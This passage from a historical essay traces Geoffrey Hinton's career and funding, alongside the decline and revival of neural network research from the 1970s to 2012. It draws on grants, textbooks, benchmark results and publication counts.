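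Hinton instead found a postdoc at San Diego with Donald Norman and David Rumelhart, and he found it a "huge liberation" to be somewhere that people didn't dismiss neural networks as obvious nonsense. He told Mitchell that Britain was a small country with room for only one ideology. When he returned to work at an applied psychology unit in Cambridge, he had to do applied work. He designed a display that would have let the telephone company monitor its switching centres on a workstation. The company praised his report but kept its old display, a wall twenty feet high, because it impressed visitors and the managers feared for their budget without it.

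Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh hired him in 1982. Scott Fahlman, a computer scientist there who knew him from workshops, pushed for the appointment, and Hinton says that a private university did not have to advertise widely. He warned the head of department, Nico Habermann, that he didn't know any computer science. Habermann replied that they had people who did. Hinton said they could pay him whatever they liked, accepted $26,000, and later found that this was $10,000 less than the next-lowest-paid professor. (He got a big rise every year after that.)

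Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI, was the most senior AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon. According to Hinton, Newell thought neural networks were nonsense but wasn't certain, and believed a big AI department should have one person working on them in case they worked. He and Hinton taught a graduate course together. Newell also had a reason for doubt, because in speech recognition a fairly simple statistical method that learned from data had beaten a large, elaborate symbolic system. Hinton remembers him taking the defeat seriously and asking how it could have happened.

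Keeping one dissenter is cheap insurance, and a large department can afford it more easily than a country with one AI job. It was especially cheap in this case because, in the month Hinton started, he also began a three-year grant of $462,011 from the System Development Foundation, a private foundation that also helped pay for the San Diego group. The grant came to about $154,000 a year, nearly six times his salary. Hinton does not mention it when he tells Mitchell how he got the job, so it is unclear whether Carnegie Mellon knew about it when it made the offer. Setting aside one place for neural networks also limits how many researchers in the field a department will hire. Thirty years later, the AI group at Toronto cited a "quota" when it refused to hire Hinton's former student.

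According to a 2015 profile in the Chronicle of Higher Education, quoted in Slashdot's *The Believers*, the System Development Foundation approached Hinton. A stranger telephoned one night and said he wanted to fund long-range speculative research, preferably research that wouldn't work, or wouldn't work for a long time. The profile gives the man's employer as the System Development Corporation, whereas the CV lists the Foundation, but the date and the sum make the call quite believable. The profile also suggests that neural networks might have died without this call. That is doubtful, because the San Diego group was already at work and Hopfield published his network the same year.

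### Posts and money

| Dates | Post | Who paid, where known |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–75 | PhD student, Edinburgh, then Sussex | The Science Research Council paid for the Edinburgh AI centre |
| Jan 1976–Sept 1978 | Research fellow, Sussex | Unknown |
| Oct 1978–Sept 1980 | Visiting scholar, University of California, San Diego | Unknown |
| Oct 1980–Sept 1982 | Scientific officer, Applied Psychology Unit, Cambridge, with six months back in San Diego | Medical Research Council |
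| Oct 1982–June 1987 | Assistant, then associate professor, Carnegie Mellon | System Development Foundation; Sloan Foundation; Office of Naval Research; National Science Foundation |
| July 1987–June 1998 | Professor, Toronto | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research; Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council; research centres; companies including Apple and DuPont |
| July 1998–Sept 2001 | Founding director, Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, London | Gatsby Foundation, £10 million over ten years |
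| Oct 2001–Dec 2013 | Professor, Toronto | Canada Research Chair, $200,000 a year; the Research Council; the Canadian Institute, $500,000 a year for a programme from 2004 |
| From March 2013 | Half-time researcher, Google | Google |

The sums for Toronto are in Canadian dollars, here and below, unless marked otherwise.

In the ten years before 1982, Hinton moved between four institutions, and his only professor's job was a six-month visiting post. For the next thirty years, he always had a senior or fairly secure professorship.

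His basic grant from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, Canada's main public funder of science, is the most useful funding record in the CV because it spans the second decline. It was $36,000 a year in 1987, $55,428 in 1990, $61,750 in 1993, $82,500 in 1996, $121,000 in 2002 and $122,000 in 2007. It more than tripled in twenty years, well ahead of inflation, and the largest increases came when neural networks were out of favour. The council's reviewers evidently thought well of Hinton, whatever they thought of neural networks. His grants can't show how they treated researchers with the same interests but weaker reputations.

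Hinton told Robinson, in *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, that the council's money for curiosity-driven research did far more to revolutionise AI than funding aimed at short-term industrial relevance. He also received plenty of the second kind. Apple gave US$50,000 a year for several years for work on speech and handwriting, DuPont funded work on predicting the structure of molecules, and a Canadian federal network provided $279,517 in 1990 for adaptive interfaces. These grants kept a neural network laboratory running, even if the best ideas came from elsewhere.

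### Why he left the United States

Hinton left Carnegie Mellon in 1987, just after the backpropagation paper, when neural networks were in fashion again. According to Onstad, he was a socialist who objected to the Reagan government's interference in Central America. Onstad also writes that Hinton and his wife Rosalind were about to adopt two children from South America and did not want to raise them in the United States. He was also uneasy that the Defense Department paid for most American AI research. He told Global News that he liked Canadian society and its funding for basic research, which was "not very much money" but came without demands for big applications.

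Hinton's objection to military money needs a small qualification. In January 1986 he and the psychologist James McClelland began a two-year grant of $394,843 from the Office of Naval Research for "learning in massively parallel networks." He may have disliked the money and taken it anyway. Still, the navy was willing to fund him, and he went to Canada for less. His first Canadian operating grant was worth less than a fifth of the navy grant per year, though it was his alone.

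### The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research

The other attraction was a fellowship from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which uses public and private money to bring together researchers from different universities to work on long-term questions. Hinton told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that he came to Canada partly because of the fellowship, which let him do research alongside his teaching at Toronto. He joined CIFAR's first programme, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, and remained a fellow until he left for London in 1998. His list of grants includes none from CIFAR in those years, so the fellowship probably paid for his salary and time and left him to find money for his laboratory elsewhere.

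Hinton came back from London in October 2001. CIFAR held a workshop in Toronto on the future of machine learning in July 2002, and in 2003 it gave him $10,000 to develop a proposal. In 2004 it approved a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, with Hinton as director. The budget was $2.5 million over five years, and CIFAR renewed the programme in 2009 for the same amount. Onstad dates the programme to Hinton's arrival in 1987, which is 17 years too early.

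A CIFAR article by Sandusky (2024), *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, names Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and David Fleet among those who proposed the programme with Hinton. The programme's stated aim was to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. It did not include the words "neural networks", perhaps out of tact, since most academics were still largely uninterested in them in 2004, according to the Wired profile *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014). Hinton was also sincere about studying the brain, and the group included biologists, neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists as well as engineers and computer scientists.

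Hinton chose the members himself, by invitation. Besides Hinton, Bengio and Fleet, Sandusky names Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas. Zemel, Frey and Salakhutdinov were current or former PhD students of Hinton's, and Welling had written several papers with him. Because Hinton chose them, members didn't have to persuade a committee that neural networks were worth studying. But the selection depended completely on one director's taste, and a director with worse judgement could have used the same freedom to support his friends.

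Even if those eleven people had been the whole membership, $500,000 a year would have come to about $45,000 each, too little to run a laboratory. Much of the programme's work was bringing people together. The CV lists 17 CIFAR workshops between July 2004 and April 2012. Many were in Vancouver in December, when the field's main conference was there, and one, in May 2011, was about using graphics chips for machine learning. The programme also held a five-day summer school in Toronto every year from 2005 to 2011. The first had 28 students, who had to compete for places. At the 2007 school, according to CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), Hinton and Bengio taught networks with many layers, and other lecturers taught biological vision and visual illusions.

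CIFAR has an interest in telling this story because the story helps it raise money. Sandusky says that opinion about neural networks changed "with the support of CIFAR," which is true but incomplete. The programme did not rescue Hinton, who by 2004 already had $321,000 a year from his research chair and the research council. The Gatsby Foundation had also given his London unit £1 million a year, well over four times the CIFAR budget. The programme probably mattered most to students and to people who had fewer allies where they worked.

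### Was it a wilderness?

People often describe these decades as Hinton's years in the wilderness, which is fair for the period before 1982. He had short contracts, few prospects, and at least one job that took him away from neural networks. But his standing was already changing by the end of that period. Robert Wright's article based on their 1983 interview, published in The Wilson Quarterly in early 1984, described his approach as outside the mainstream but one that "some tout as the new wave in AI" (quoted in Wright 2026, *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*). This is better evidence than most later recollections because it was written before anyone knew how things would turn out.

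After 1982 Hinton lacked agreement much more than he lacked support. Here are some of his honours before the image-recognition result of 2012:

- Governing council of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, 1988 to 1991, and fellow of the association from 1991
- President of the Cognitive Science Society, 1992 to 1993
- Fellow of the Royal Society of Canada, 1996, and of the Royal Society in London, 1998
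- The first David E. Rumelhart Prize, 2001
- The Research Excellence Award of the main international AI conference, 2005
- The Gerhard Herzberg Canada Gold Medal, 2010

Two of these came from the AI establishment that is said to have shut him out. They also complicate his complaint in the Nobel interview that mainstream AI researchers kept neural network papers out of their journals. The field's leading journal, Artificial Intelligence, published neural network papers by him in 1989 and 1990, and he served on its editorial board. None of his later journal papers appeared there, which fits the complaint better, though he may have stopped submitting to it. Thirty students finished PhDs under him between 1987 and 2011.

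Hinton did reach a low point in the 1990s, for reasons that had little to do with neural networks. His wife, Rosalind, died of cancer in 1994, leaving him with two small children, one of whom had learning difficulties. He had to be home by six every evening. He told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, that he was "dead in the water at forty-six." His CV lists no refereed journal paper for 1994. But five of his students finished PhDs that year, and a federal research network awarded him and three colleagues $669,376.

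Being out of fashion also gave Hinton a large advantage in attracting good students. Ilya Sutskever, who joined the Toronto lab in the early 2000s, told Onstad that he and about ten other students felt like outsiders with a rare insight. Hinton told Mitchell that because so few researchers believed in neural networks, the good students who did came to work for those few. He called it luck. A less well-known researcher without a chair or a research institute behind him might have attracted no students.

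Hinton's memory seems fairly reliable about who helped him and where he worked, but less so about how alone he was. His story of the six-month promises is also subject to survivorship bias, since another student might have run out of extensions.

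## Published records of the second decline and the return, 1986 to 2012

Hinton's grants kept growing while neural networks went out of fashion, so his CV is a poor guide to how other researchers in the field fared. Conference papers, a government study and published test results are better guides, and the earliest of them show a boom in neural network research.

Bernard Widrow, who had given up on multilayer networks in the 1960s, went to a neural network meeting at Snowbird, Utah, in April 1986. A speaker mentioned work Widrow had done in 1963. Nobody in the room recognised him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself. He told Olazaran that it was like a family reunion with people he had never met. Some of the papers made sense and some didn't, he said, but nobody was being terribly critical. Fourteen months later, the first big conference on the subject, in San Diego, drew between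 1,500 and 2,000 people, and 25 companies showed their products.

One thing that excited people was NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to read English aloud. It took in seven letters at a time and chose a sound for the middle one, using the other six as context. After training on 1,024 words it was 95% accurate on those words and 78% accurate on a further passage. DECtalk, a commercial program that used rules, did better. But DECtalk had taken about fifteen years to develop and NETtalk had taken a summer, and neural network researchers made much of the difference. (Dennis Klatt, whose work DECtalk was based on, replied that the part NETtalk imitated had taken only three years.)

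### DARPA's study and what came of it

In October 1987 DARPA began a five-month review of the field, directed by Widrow, which led to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). Its panels listened to about 250 presentations, including one by Minsky called "Progress in Neural Networks?" The physicist Richard Feynman, who died before the study was finished, asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other methods did the same job. Panel members kept returning to his questions. Widrow complained in his overview that extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over the work.

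The panels concluded that computing power was the main obstacle, and that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness." They were right about the computers, but their optimism needs some discounting because many panel members worked on neural networks and stood to gain from a large programme.

The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who had commissioned the study, reportedly told a conference in 1988 that the technology was more important than the atom bomb. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year, compared with the nearly $49 million a year proposed. Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, called even this a gamble. He said people believed that large networks would do well on large problems, but the theory was not good enough to support that belief. One of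 the programme's goals was to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and conventional methods on the same tasks.

Fields's doubt was reasonable, and others shared it. Tomaso Poggio, a vision researcher at MIT who sat on one of the study's panels, said in 1988 that once the hype disappeared there was a good possibility neural networks would "go the way of perceptrons." Olazaran, finishing his thesis in 1991, thought that this time the dispute would not end with either side being rejected. Poggio's prediction was closer to what happened over the next fifteen years or so. But symbolic AI was losing ground too, and the researchers who gave up neural networks mostly moved to statistical methods.

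### The digit reader at Bell Labs

Yann LeCun spent a year as a postdoc with Hinton in Toronto and joined Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, in 1988, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. There he worked on convolutional networks, which are designed for images. An ordinary network has a separate weight for every connection, so it has to learn to recognize a vertical stroke separately in each part of the picture. A convolutional network learns one small patch of weights and applies it across the whole picture.

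Sharing weights greatly reduces the number a network needs. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, described a simple example built at Microsoft. Its first layer has five detectors, each a patch of 5 by 5 weights that the network applies at 13 by 13 positions. This makes 845 units, each connected to 25 pixels. With a separate weight for every connection, the layer would need 21,125 weights. Because the units share weights, it needs 125, leaving aside one threshold per detector. A network with fewer weights needs fewer examples to set them.

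Bell Labs first trained its networks on handwritten ZIP codes supplied by the US Postal Service, and designed special chips to run them. After field trials, NCR built the digit reader into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. LeCun usually says it read between 10% and 20% of all American cheques in the early 2000s.

Banks began using a neural network at about the time researchers were losing interest in the subject. It is a little odd that this success didn't do more for the field's standing. Simard and colleagues thought engineers avoided convolutional networks because the networks were so complicated to program. Reading ten digits may also have looked like a narrow problem, with no obvious path to recognizing photographs.

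### Why support vector machines won

The strongest rival also came out of Bell Labs, where Vladimir Vapnik worked in the same department as LeCun. His support vector machine, like the perceptron, separates two kinds of points with a straight line. Usually many lines will work. A perceptron stops at the first one it finds, while a support vector machine finds the line with the widest empty strip around it, because a wide strip leaves room for new points that fall slightly off the old ones. The line is w·x + b = 0, and w·x + b must be at least 1 for points of one kind and at most −1 for points of the other. The strip is then 2/|w| wide, so the smallest |w| that meets these requirements gives the widest strip. This problem has a single best answer, and standard methods reliably find it.

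Many tasks, including XOR, have no such line. The remedy is to add new inputs computed from the old ones. For XOR, adding the product of the two inputs makes a single layer of weights enough, because x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 gives the right answer in all four cases. The product replaces the extra middle unit in a neural network and needs no training. An image has an enormous number of such products, but the method only compares examples two at a time, and a formula called a kernel gives the result of each comparison without listing the products. For instance, squaring 1 + u·v compares the examples u and v on every product of two inputs at once.

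Vapnik had also proved limits on the error rate of such a program on new examples. The limits were usually too loose to predict the real error rate, but they gave the method a theoretical basis. Backpropagation still had no guarantee, and training the same network from different starting weights could produce different results.

Vapnik and the head of the department, Larry Jackel, bet two dinners on the matter in March 1995, with LeCun as witness. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand quantitatively why big neural networks worked on large datasets, and he lost. Vapnik also lost his bet, which was that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks like those of 1995.

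Networks with many layers were also hard to train because the error signal shrank as backpropagation carried it back through them. The units of the time used an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4, and backpropagation multiplies the signal by that slope at each layer. After five layers the signal is at most about a thousandth of its original size, unless large weights make up for it, so the layers nearest the input barely learned. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that around the year 2000, researchers widely presumed backpropagation could not find the best weights in convolutional networks, and regarded the networks as black boxes that used a lot of computing time for little improvement.

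Test results gave people good reason to switch away from neural networks. Caltech-101, a standard test of object recognition, has 101 categories, and the usual procedure allowed only 30 training images for each. LeCun (2009) showed an audience the scores under the word "ouch." A convolutional network trained by backpropagation alone got 29.0% of the test images right, while a support vector machine using hand-designed descriptions of local edges got 64.6%. LeCun (2008), in *Deep Learning*, had already conceded that only the shallow approach with hand-built features worked with so few images. The network had to learn all its features, including how to detect edges, from about 3,000 images, while the support vector machine used features based on decades of earlier research.

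The gap was much smaller on handwritten digits, where a standard test called MNIST offers 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Simard and colleagues collected these results:

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network, two layers of weights | 1.6% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5, a Bell Labs convolutional network | 0.8% |
| Several Bell Labs convolutional networks combined | 0.7% |
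| Support vector machine adapted to small shifts in the image | 0.6% |
| Simard and colleagues' convolutional network, 2003 | 0.4% |

Neural networks and support vector machines each held the lead at different times, and the lowest error rates differ by 10 or 20 digits out of 10,000. Simard and colleagues won mostly by making more training data, distorting the existing digits with smooth random wobbles like those of an unsteady hand. In 2000, either method could give excellent results, but the support vector machine had fewer settings to adjust. Simard and colleagues thought research on neural networks had slowed because people believed that training them took "arcane black magic."

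The same thing happened outside vision. *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026) traces the methods named in papers of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Support vector machines first appeared in those papers in 2000, for one narrow task, and by 2004 they were the most influential algorithm. Schmidhuber, who has spent his career on neural networks and had no reason to favor rival methods, writes in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that support vector machines and other non-neural methods dominated many practical uses of pattern recognition in the decade around 2000.

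### The stories of rejection

Neural network researchers often say that conferences rejected their papers because of the subject. The best-known evidence comes from Simard and colleagues, who wrote in 2003 about Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine learning conference. They said its organisers had pointed out in 2000 that the term "neural networks" in a title was negatively correlated with acceptance, while "support vector machines" was positively correlated.

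The reported correlation between having "neural networks" in a paper's title and being rejected is probably real. Platt had invented a popular way of training support vector machines, so he was unlikely to be speaking out of resentment. But the paper gives no figures, and the correlation need not come from prejudice. If the strongest researchers had already moved to newer methods, the papers that still had neural networks in the title may have been weaker on average. Authors could also use neural networks without mentioning them in the title.

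LeCun's 2012 letter is more useful than a recollection because it was written at the time. He wrote to the organisers of CVPR, the main computer vision conference, to withdraw a paper because he thought its reviews were ridiculous, and the letter spread online. The conference therefore never formally rejected the paper. The copy that circulated left out the title, but one paper from his laboratory fits. Farabet, Couprie and colleagues (2012), in *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers*, used a convolutional network to label every pixel of a photograph with a category such as road, sky or building. They reported record accuracy on three datasets, with a system about ten times faster than its competitors. They posted the paper in February 2012, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published it that June. If this is the right paper, the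 vision reviewers seem to have misjudged it badly, but for LeCun the result was only a few months' delay and a different audience.

The stories about Hinton and Bengio are based on memory. Hinton has said in lectures that NIPS once turned down a paper of his on deep learning because it had already accepted one on the topic, and that a reviewer told Bengio neural networks had no place at a machine learning conference. In Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning*, Bengio recalls that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to twist his students' arms to get them to work on neural networks because they feared rejection. This is more informative than a single bad review, since fear can drive researchers out of a field even if no papers are rejected. However, in 2006 NIPS did publish a paper by Bengio and his students on training deep networks layer by layer, so it was not closed to the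 subject.

Conferences did not publish their rejections in those years, so the lack of records doesn't show that the stories are false. LeCun and Bengio later founded a conference, ICLR, where authors post their papers when they submit them and anyone can later see which were rejected (KDnuggets, *The ICLR Experiment*, 2016). When LeCun was asked in 2021 whether NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) would dare to reject him, he replied that it had done so a number of times, and that many of the rejections were proper, though some of the papers were very good (Analytics India Magazine).

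Neural network researchers also had their own annual meeting, the Snowbird workshop, where Widrow had introduced himself in 1986. It ran until 2012. KDnuggets credits LeCun with running it throughout, but he can't have run it in the first year, when he was still a student in Paris.

### Pretraining, speech and ImageNet

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way around the problem of the fading error signal, which was to train a deep network one layer at a time. The first layer learned to represent the images well enough to reconstruct them from its own activity. They then fixed its weights and trained the next layer on its activity. After stacking several layers, they adjusted all the weights together. By then the early layers already held useful features, so it mattered less that the error signal reaching them was weak. People call the layer-by-layer stage pretraining,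 and for the lower layers it needs no labelled examples.

On the MNIST digits, their network had an error rate of 1.25%, against 1.4% for a support vector machine and about 1.5% for an ordinary network trained by backpropagation. Simard's convolutional network had reached 0.4% three years earlier without any pretraining, but unlike Hinton's network, it used the layout of the image and extra distorted digits. The improvement was modest, and its main effect was to persuade people that deep networks could be trained at all. Hinton's Canadian programme gave those people somewhere to meet.

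Schmidhuber disputes Hinton's place in this history. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he points out that his own group used a similar trick to train very deep networks in the early 1990s, with Swiss, German and European public money, and that Dana Ballard had published the idea of stacking layers in 1987. Schmidhuber often complains about credit, but the dates are easy to check, and more than one group could have had the idea of pretraining.

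Hinton next turned to speech. In 2009 he and two of his students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, tried a pretrained network on a standard test in which a program has to identify the individual sounds in recorded sentences. It got about 23% of them wrong, compared with a little over 24% for the best earlier systems. Hinton then took the method to Microsoft for a summer project. According to the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Communications of the ACM, a professor and two students matched in a matter of months a system the company had worked on for over a decade. By 2011 Microsoft researchers had cut the errors on a test of telephone conversations from 27.4% of words to 18.5%. Another of Hinton's students took the approach to Google, which soon put it on Android phones.

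By then pretraining was already becoming unnecessary. In 2010 Schmidhuber's group trained a network with five layers between input and output on a graphics card, using plain backpropagation and distorted copies of the training digits, and reached an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST. Researchers also replaced the S-shaped curve with one that is flat for negative sums and a straight line with a slope of 1 for positive ones, so the error signal no longer shrank as it passed through active units. LeCun later said that pretraining and several other techniques of those years were "rendered moot" by large datasets, large networks and fast computers. On his 2009 slide about Caltech-101, he had already added "or so we thought" to the claim that purely supervised training involved too many weights.

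The 2012 ImageNet contest gave each program about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, roughly 400 times as many as Caltech-101 had allowed. With five guesses per test image, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's entry missed 15.3% of the images. The runner-up, which combined several classifiers trained on hand-designed features, missed 26.2%. In a 2015 review in Nature, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton described this 42% reduction as almost halving the error rate.

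The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on a larger collection of about 15 million labelled images. Five networks trained only on the contest's images had a combined error rate of 16.4%, and a single network had 18.2%, still eight percentage points better than the runner-up. Each was a convolutional network descended from LeCun's digit reader, with about 60 million weights, and took five or six days to train on two graphics cards. The three researchers left out the layer-by-layer pretraining of 2006 to keep the experiments simple, though they expected it to help.

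A vision researcher interviewed in RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily* started a PhD as neural networks were going out of fashion, and heard that they did not work and should not be touched. The researcher took the advice, and so knew very little about neural networks when the 2012 result arrived "as a major tsunami."

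## Counts of papers, members and conference attendance

A student who avoids neural networks on someone's advice leaves no trace in an archive. Counts of papers, society members and conference attendees are cruder than interviews, but they cover thousands of people. Most of these counts measure AI as a whole, though, and in the 1970s AI was growing while neural networks were disappearing from its textbooks.

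### The first AI winter

Histories of AI often include a first "AI winter" from about 1974 to 1980, when funders lost patience after the Lighthill report. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, thinks it never happened. He traced the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of the report, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, or one in every eleven ACM members. SIGART grew more than fivefold between 1969 and 1978, while the ACM grew by less than half.

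Haigh also looked up the phrase "artificial intelligence" in Google's collection of scanned books. Use of the phrase stopped rising for a few years in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age for the field, and then rose steadily through the 1970s.

He traces the story of an AI winter to a few famous laboratories. ARPA had given MIT and Stanford large sums without formal competition or any promise of specific results. In the 1970s it began to ask for a military justification and attach more conditions. The researchers most affected were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many universities that had never had an ARPA contract.

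The membership figures are good evidence of interest in AI but weaker evidence of research. SIGART's bulletin counted people in other fields as part of the AI community if they merely thought AI might be relevant to them. Paper counts give a less favorable picture. Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences*, searched 137 million publications for 214 phrases associated with AI. AI's share of computer science publications fell from 3.7% in 1970 to 1.9% in 1980, then rose to 6.9% in 1990.

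A falling share need not mean fewer papers. If computer science published twice as much in 1980 as in 1970, the number of AI papers held steady, and computer science probably grew faster than that. American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1980–81, up from 2,388 ten years earlier. The phrase list is also modern and may miss terms used in 1970. So Haigh seems right that AI did not shrink, although it may have made up a smaller share of computer science papers.

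His view has not become standard. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, still dates a first winter from the mid-1970s to 1980. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the field could grow while the laboratories ARPA favoured had a bad decade.

### What the textbooks left out

Little of this growth reached neural networks. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their PhDs under Minsky. Four worked at the Stanford Research Institute, including Nils Nilsson, who had been the theorist of its Minos project.

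The most widely adopted of the seven was Patrick Winston's *Artificial Intelligence* (1977). Winston directed MIT's AI laboratory and specialised in learning and vision, the two areas where neural networks later did best, but he never mentioned them in the book. Elaine Rich, whose 1983 textbook became his main competitor, wrote two sentences about them, saying that none of the attempts to build learning programs from a random network had "met with any degree of success." This was a harsh but common reading of the evidence at the time, three years before the backpropagation paper.

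Haigh calls this a purge, which is slightly too strong. One of his seven books, Richard Duda and Peter Hart's 1973 text on pattern classification, teaches both Rosenblatt's learning rule and Widrow and Hoff's as ways of drawing a boundary between two classes. Michael Wooldridge, a British AI researcher, looked through his own books for a thread on the subject and found perceptrons in the third volume of the *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (1982), under pattern recognition (Wooldridge 2022). The method of adjusting weights step by step got one sentence there.

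The omissions lasted well beyond the revival of 1986. Matt Ginsberg's 1993 textbook explained simple neural networks clearly but gave no method for training them, and Ginsberg doubted that they could grow large enough. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the standard text, had a full chapter that covered backpropagation, but Russell and Norvig still judged neural networks in their existing form unsuitable as a basis for AI. Wooldridge, who saw neural networks as complementary to other methods, does not think the long neglect was necessarily unreasonable.

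Students taught from these books before 1990 would hardly have known that symbolic AI had a serious alternative, and the sixfold rise in degrees meant there were many such students.

### Who kept publishing in the 1970s

Most of the people who kept neural network research going in the 1970s worked outside computer science. This list is not complete:

| Researcher | Country | Field | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
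| David Willshaw | Britain | Brain theory | With von der Malsburg, how nerve fibres arrange themselves into an orderly map (1976) |
| Christoph von der Malsburg | West Germany | Physics, then brain research | How simulated cells come to respond to lines at particular angles (1973) |
| Teuvo Kohonen | Finland | Engineering physics | A memory that stores pairs of patterns in shared weights (1972) |
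| Shun-ichi Amari | Japan | Mathematical engineering | Networks that learn to recall patterns and sequences (1972) |
| Kaoru Nakano | Japan | Engineering | The Associatron, a memory that completes partial patterns (1972) |
| Kunihiko Fukushima | Japan | Engineering, at the broadcaster NHK | The cognitron, a network with several layers that learns without labelled examples (1975) |
| James Anderson | United States | Neurophysiology and psychology | A memory similar to Kohonen's (1972) |
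| Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan | United States | Theoretical biology | Equations for large groups of interacting nerve cells (1972) |
| William Little | United States | Physics | Stable states of a network, by analogy with magnets (1974) |
| Stephen Grossberg | United States | Mathematics | Networks that sort patterns into categories by themselves (1976) |

Anderson, Kohonen and Nakano, in three different countries, published memory models of roughly the same kind in 1972. For example, a network with two inputs might have to output 3 for the pattern (1, 1) and 5 for the pattern (1, −1). Multiplying each pattern by its output and adding the results gives the weights, 3 + 5 = 8 and 3 − 5 = −2. The first pattern then produces 8 − 2 = 6 and the second produces 8 + 2 = 10, and dividing by the number of inputs gives 3 and 5. The same two weights store both memories without interference because multiplying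 the patterns term by term and adding gives zero. Patterns that overlap do interfere, so the memory makes mistakes as it fills up.

Minsky said that ten years passed without a significant paper on neural networks, which is hard to accept as a general statement given the table. In 1980, Fukushima followed the cognitron with a network that applied the same detectors across the whole image, as LeCun's networks later did.

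Minsky may have had something narrower in mind. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, he complained that people had believed a false rumour that some new training method escaped the limits he and Papert had proved. As a result, he said, nobody had made progress in understanding the limits of networks with many layers and no loops. If he was judging significance by theorems about such networks, he was close to right, since most of the papers in the table are about memory or the development of the brain. The main exception on training was Werbos's thesis.

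Ten entries are still far fewer than the field once had. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes Minsky and Papert's estimate in *Perceptrons* that "perhaps as many as a hundred groups" had taken up Rosenblatt's ideas in the early days. This was a guess by two opponents of those ideas, but it gives an idea of how far the field had shrunk.

### Neural networks against symbolic AI

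*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) is the most direct attempt to measure the rivalry between connectionist and symbolic AI over time. In February 2018, the researchers searched the Web of Science, an index of academic papers, and built a collection for each side. The connectionist collection held 106,278 papers, found with terms such as "perceptron," "artificial neural network," "Boltzmann machine" and "deep learning." The symbolic collection held 65,522, found with terms such as "expert system," "theorem prover," "minimax" and "lisp." They then counted the works each collection cited and plotted the ratio of the two counts from 1935 to 2005.

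Neural networks lead symbolic AI in the 1940s and 1950s, when research on them was part of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Symbolic AI overtakes them during the 1960s and stays ahead until the early 1990s. From the mid-1990s, neural networks are clearly ahead.

The last of these results is odd, because neural networks are supposed to have gone out of fashion in the mid-1990s. Part of the explanation is how the curve dates citations. Nobody was writing about perceptrons or deep learning in 1935, so the curve evidently places each cited work in the year it came out, regardless of when the citing paper appeared. A 1997 paper that hardly anyone read until 2013 therefore counts as influential in 1997. Many papers from the boom after 2012 cite older work on neural networks, which inflates that work's apparent influence in the late 1990s. The same effect inflates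 the 1970s figures, yet symbolic AI still leads in that decade, so the evidence for the first decline is much stronger than the evidence against the second.

The ratio also compares neural networks with symbolic AI, a rival that was collapsing. Neither set of search terms includes support vector machines, which drew many people away from neural networks around 2000. In a separate map of the 100 most-cited authors in papers that mention AI, Vapnik is on the connectionist side. Some of the symbolic terms could match unrelated papers, since "minimax" is common in statistics and "lisp" can refer to a speech defect.

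Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, counted papers in the Scopus index by keyword rather than dividing them into two camps. Their counts start in 1962 for the United States and 1981 for China. American output grew by about 11% a year for more than half a century, with no visible AI winter. The share of American papers on neural networks rose sharply around 1990, then fell as the mix of topics widened. The keyword "neural network" appeared on 75 American papers in 1987 and 220 Chinese papers in 1993.

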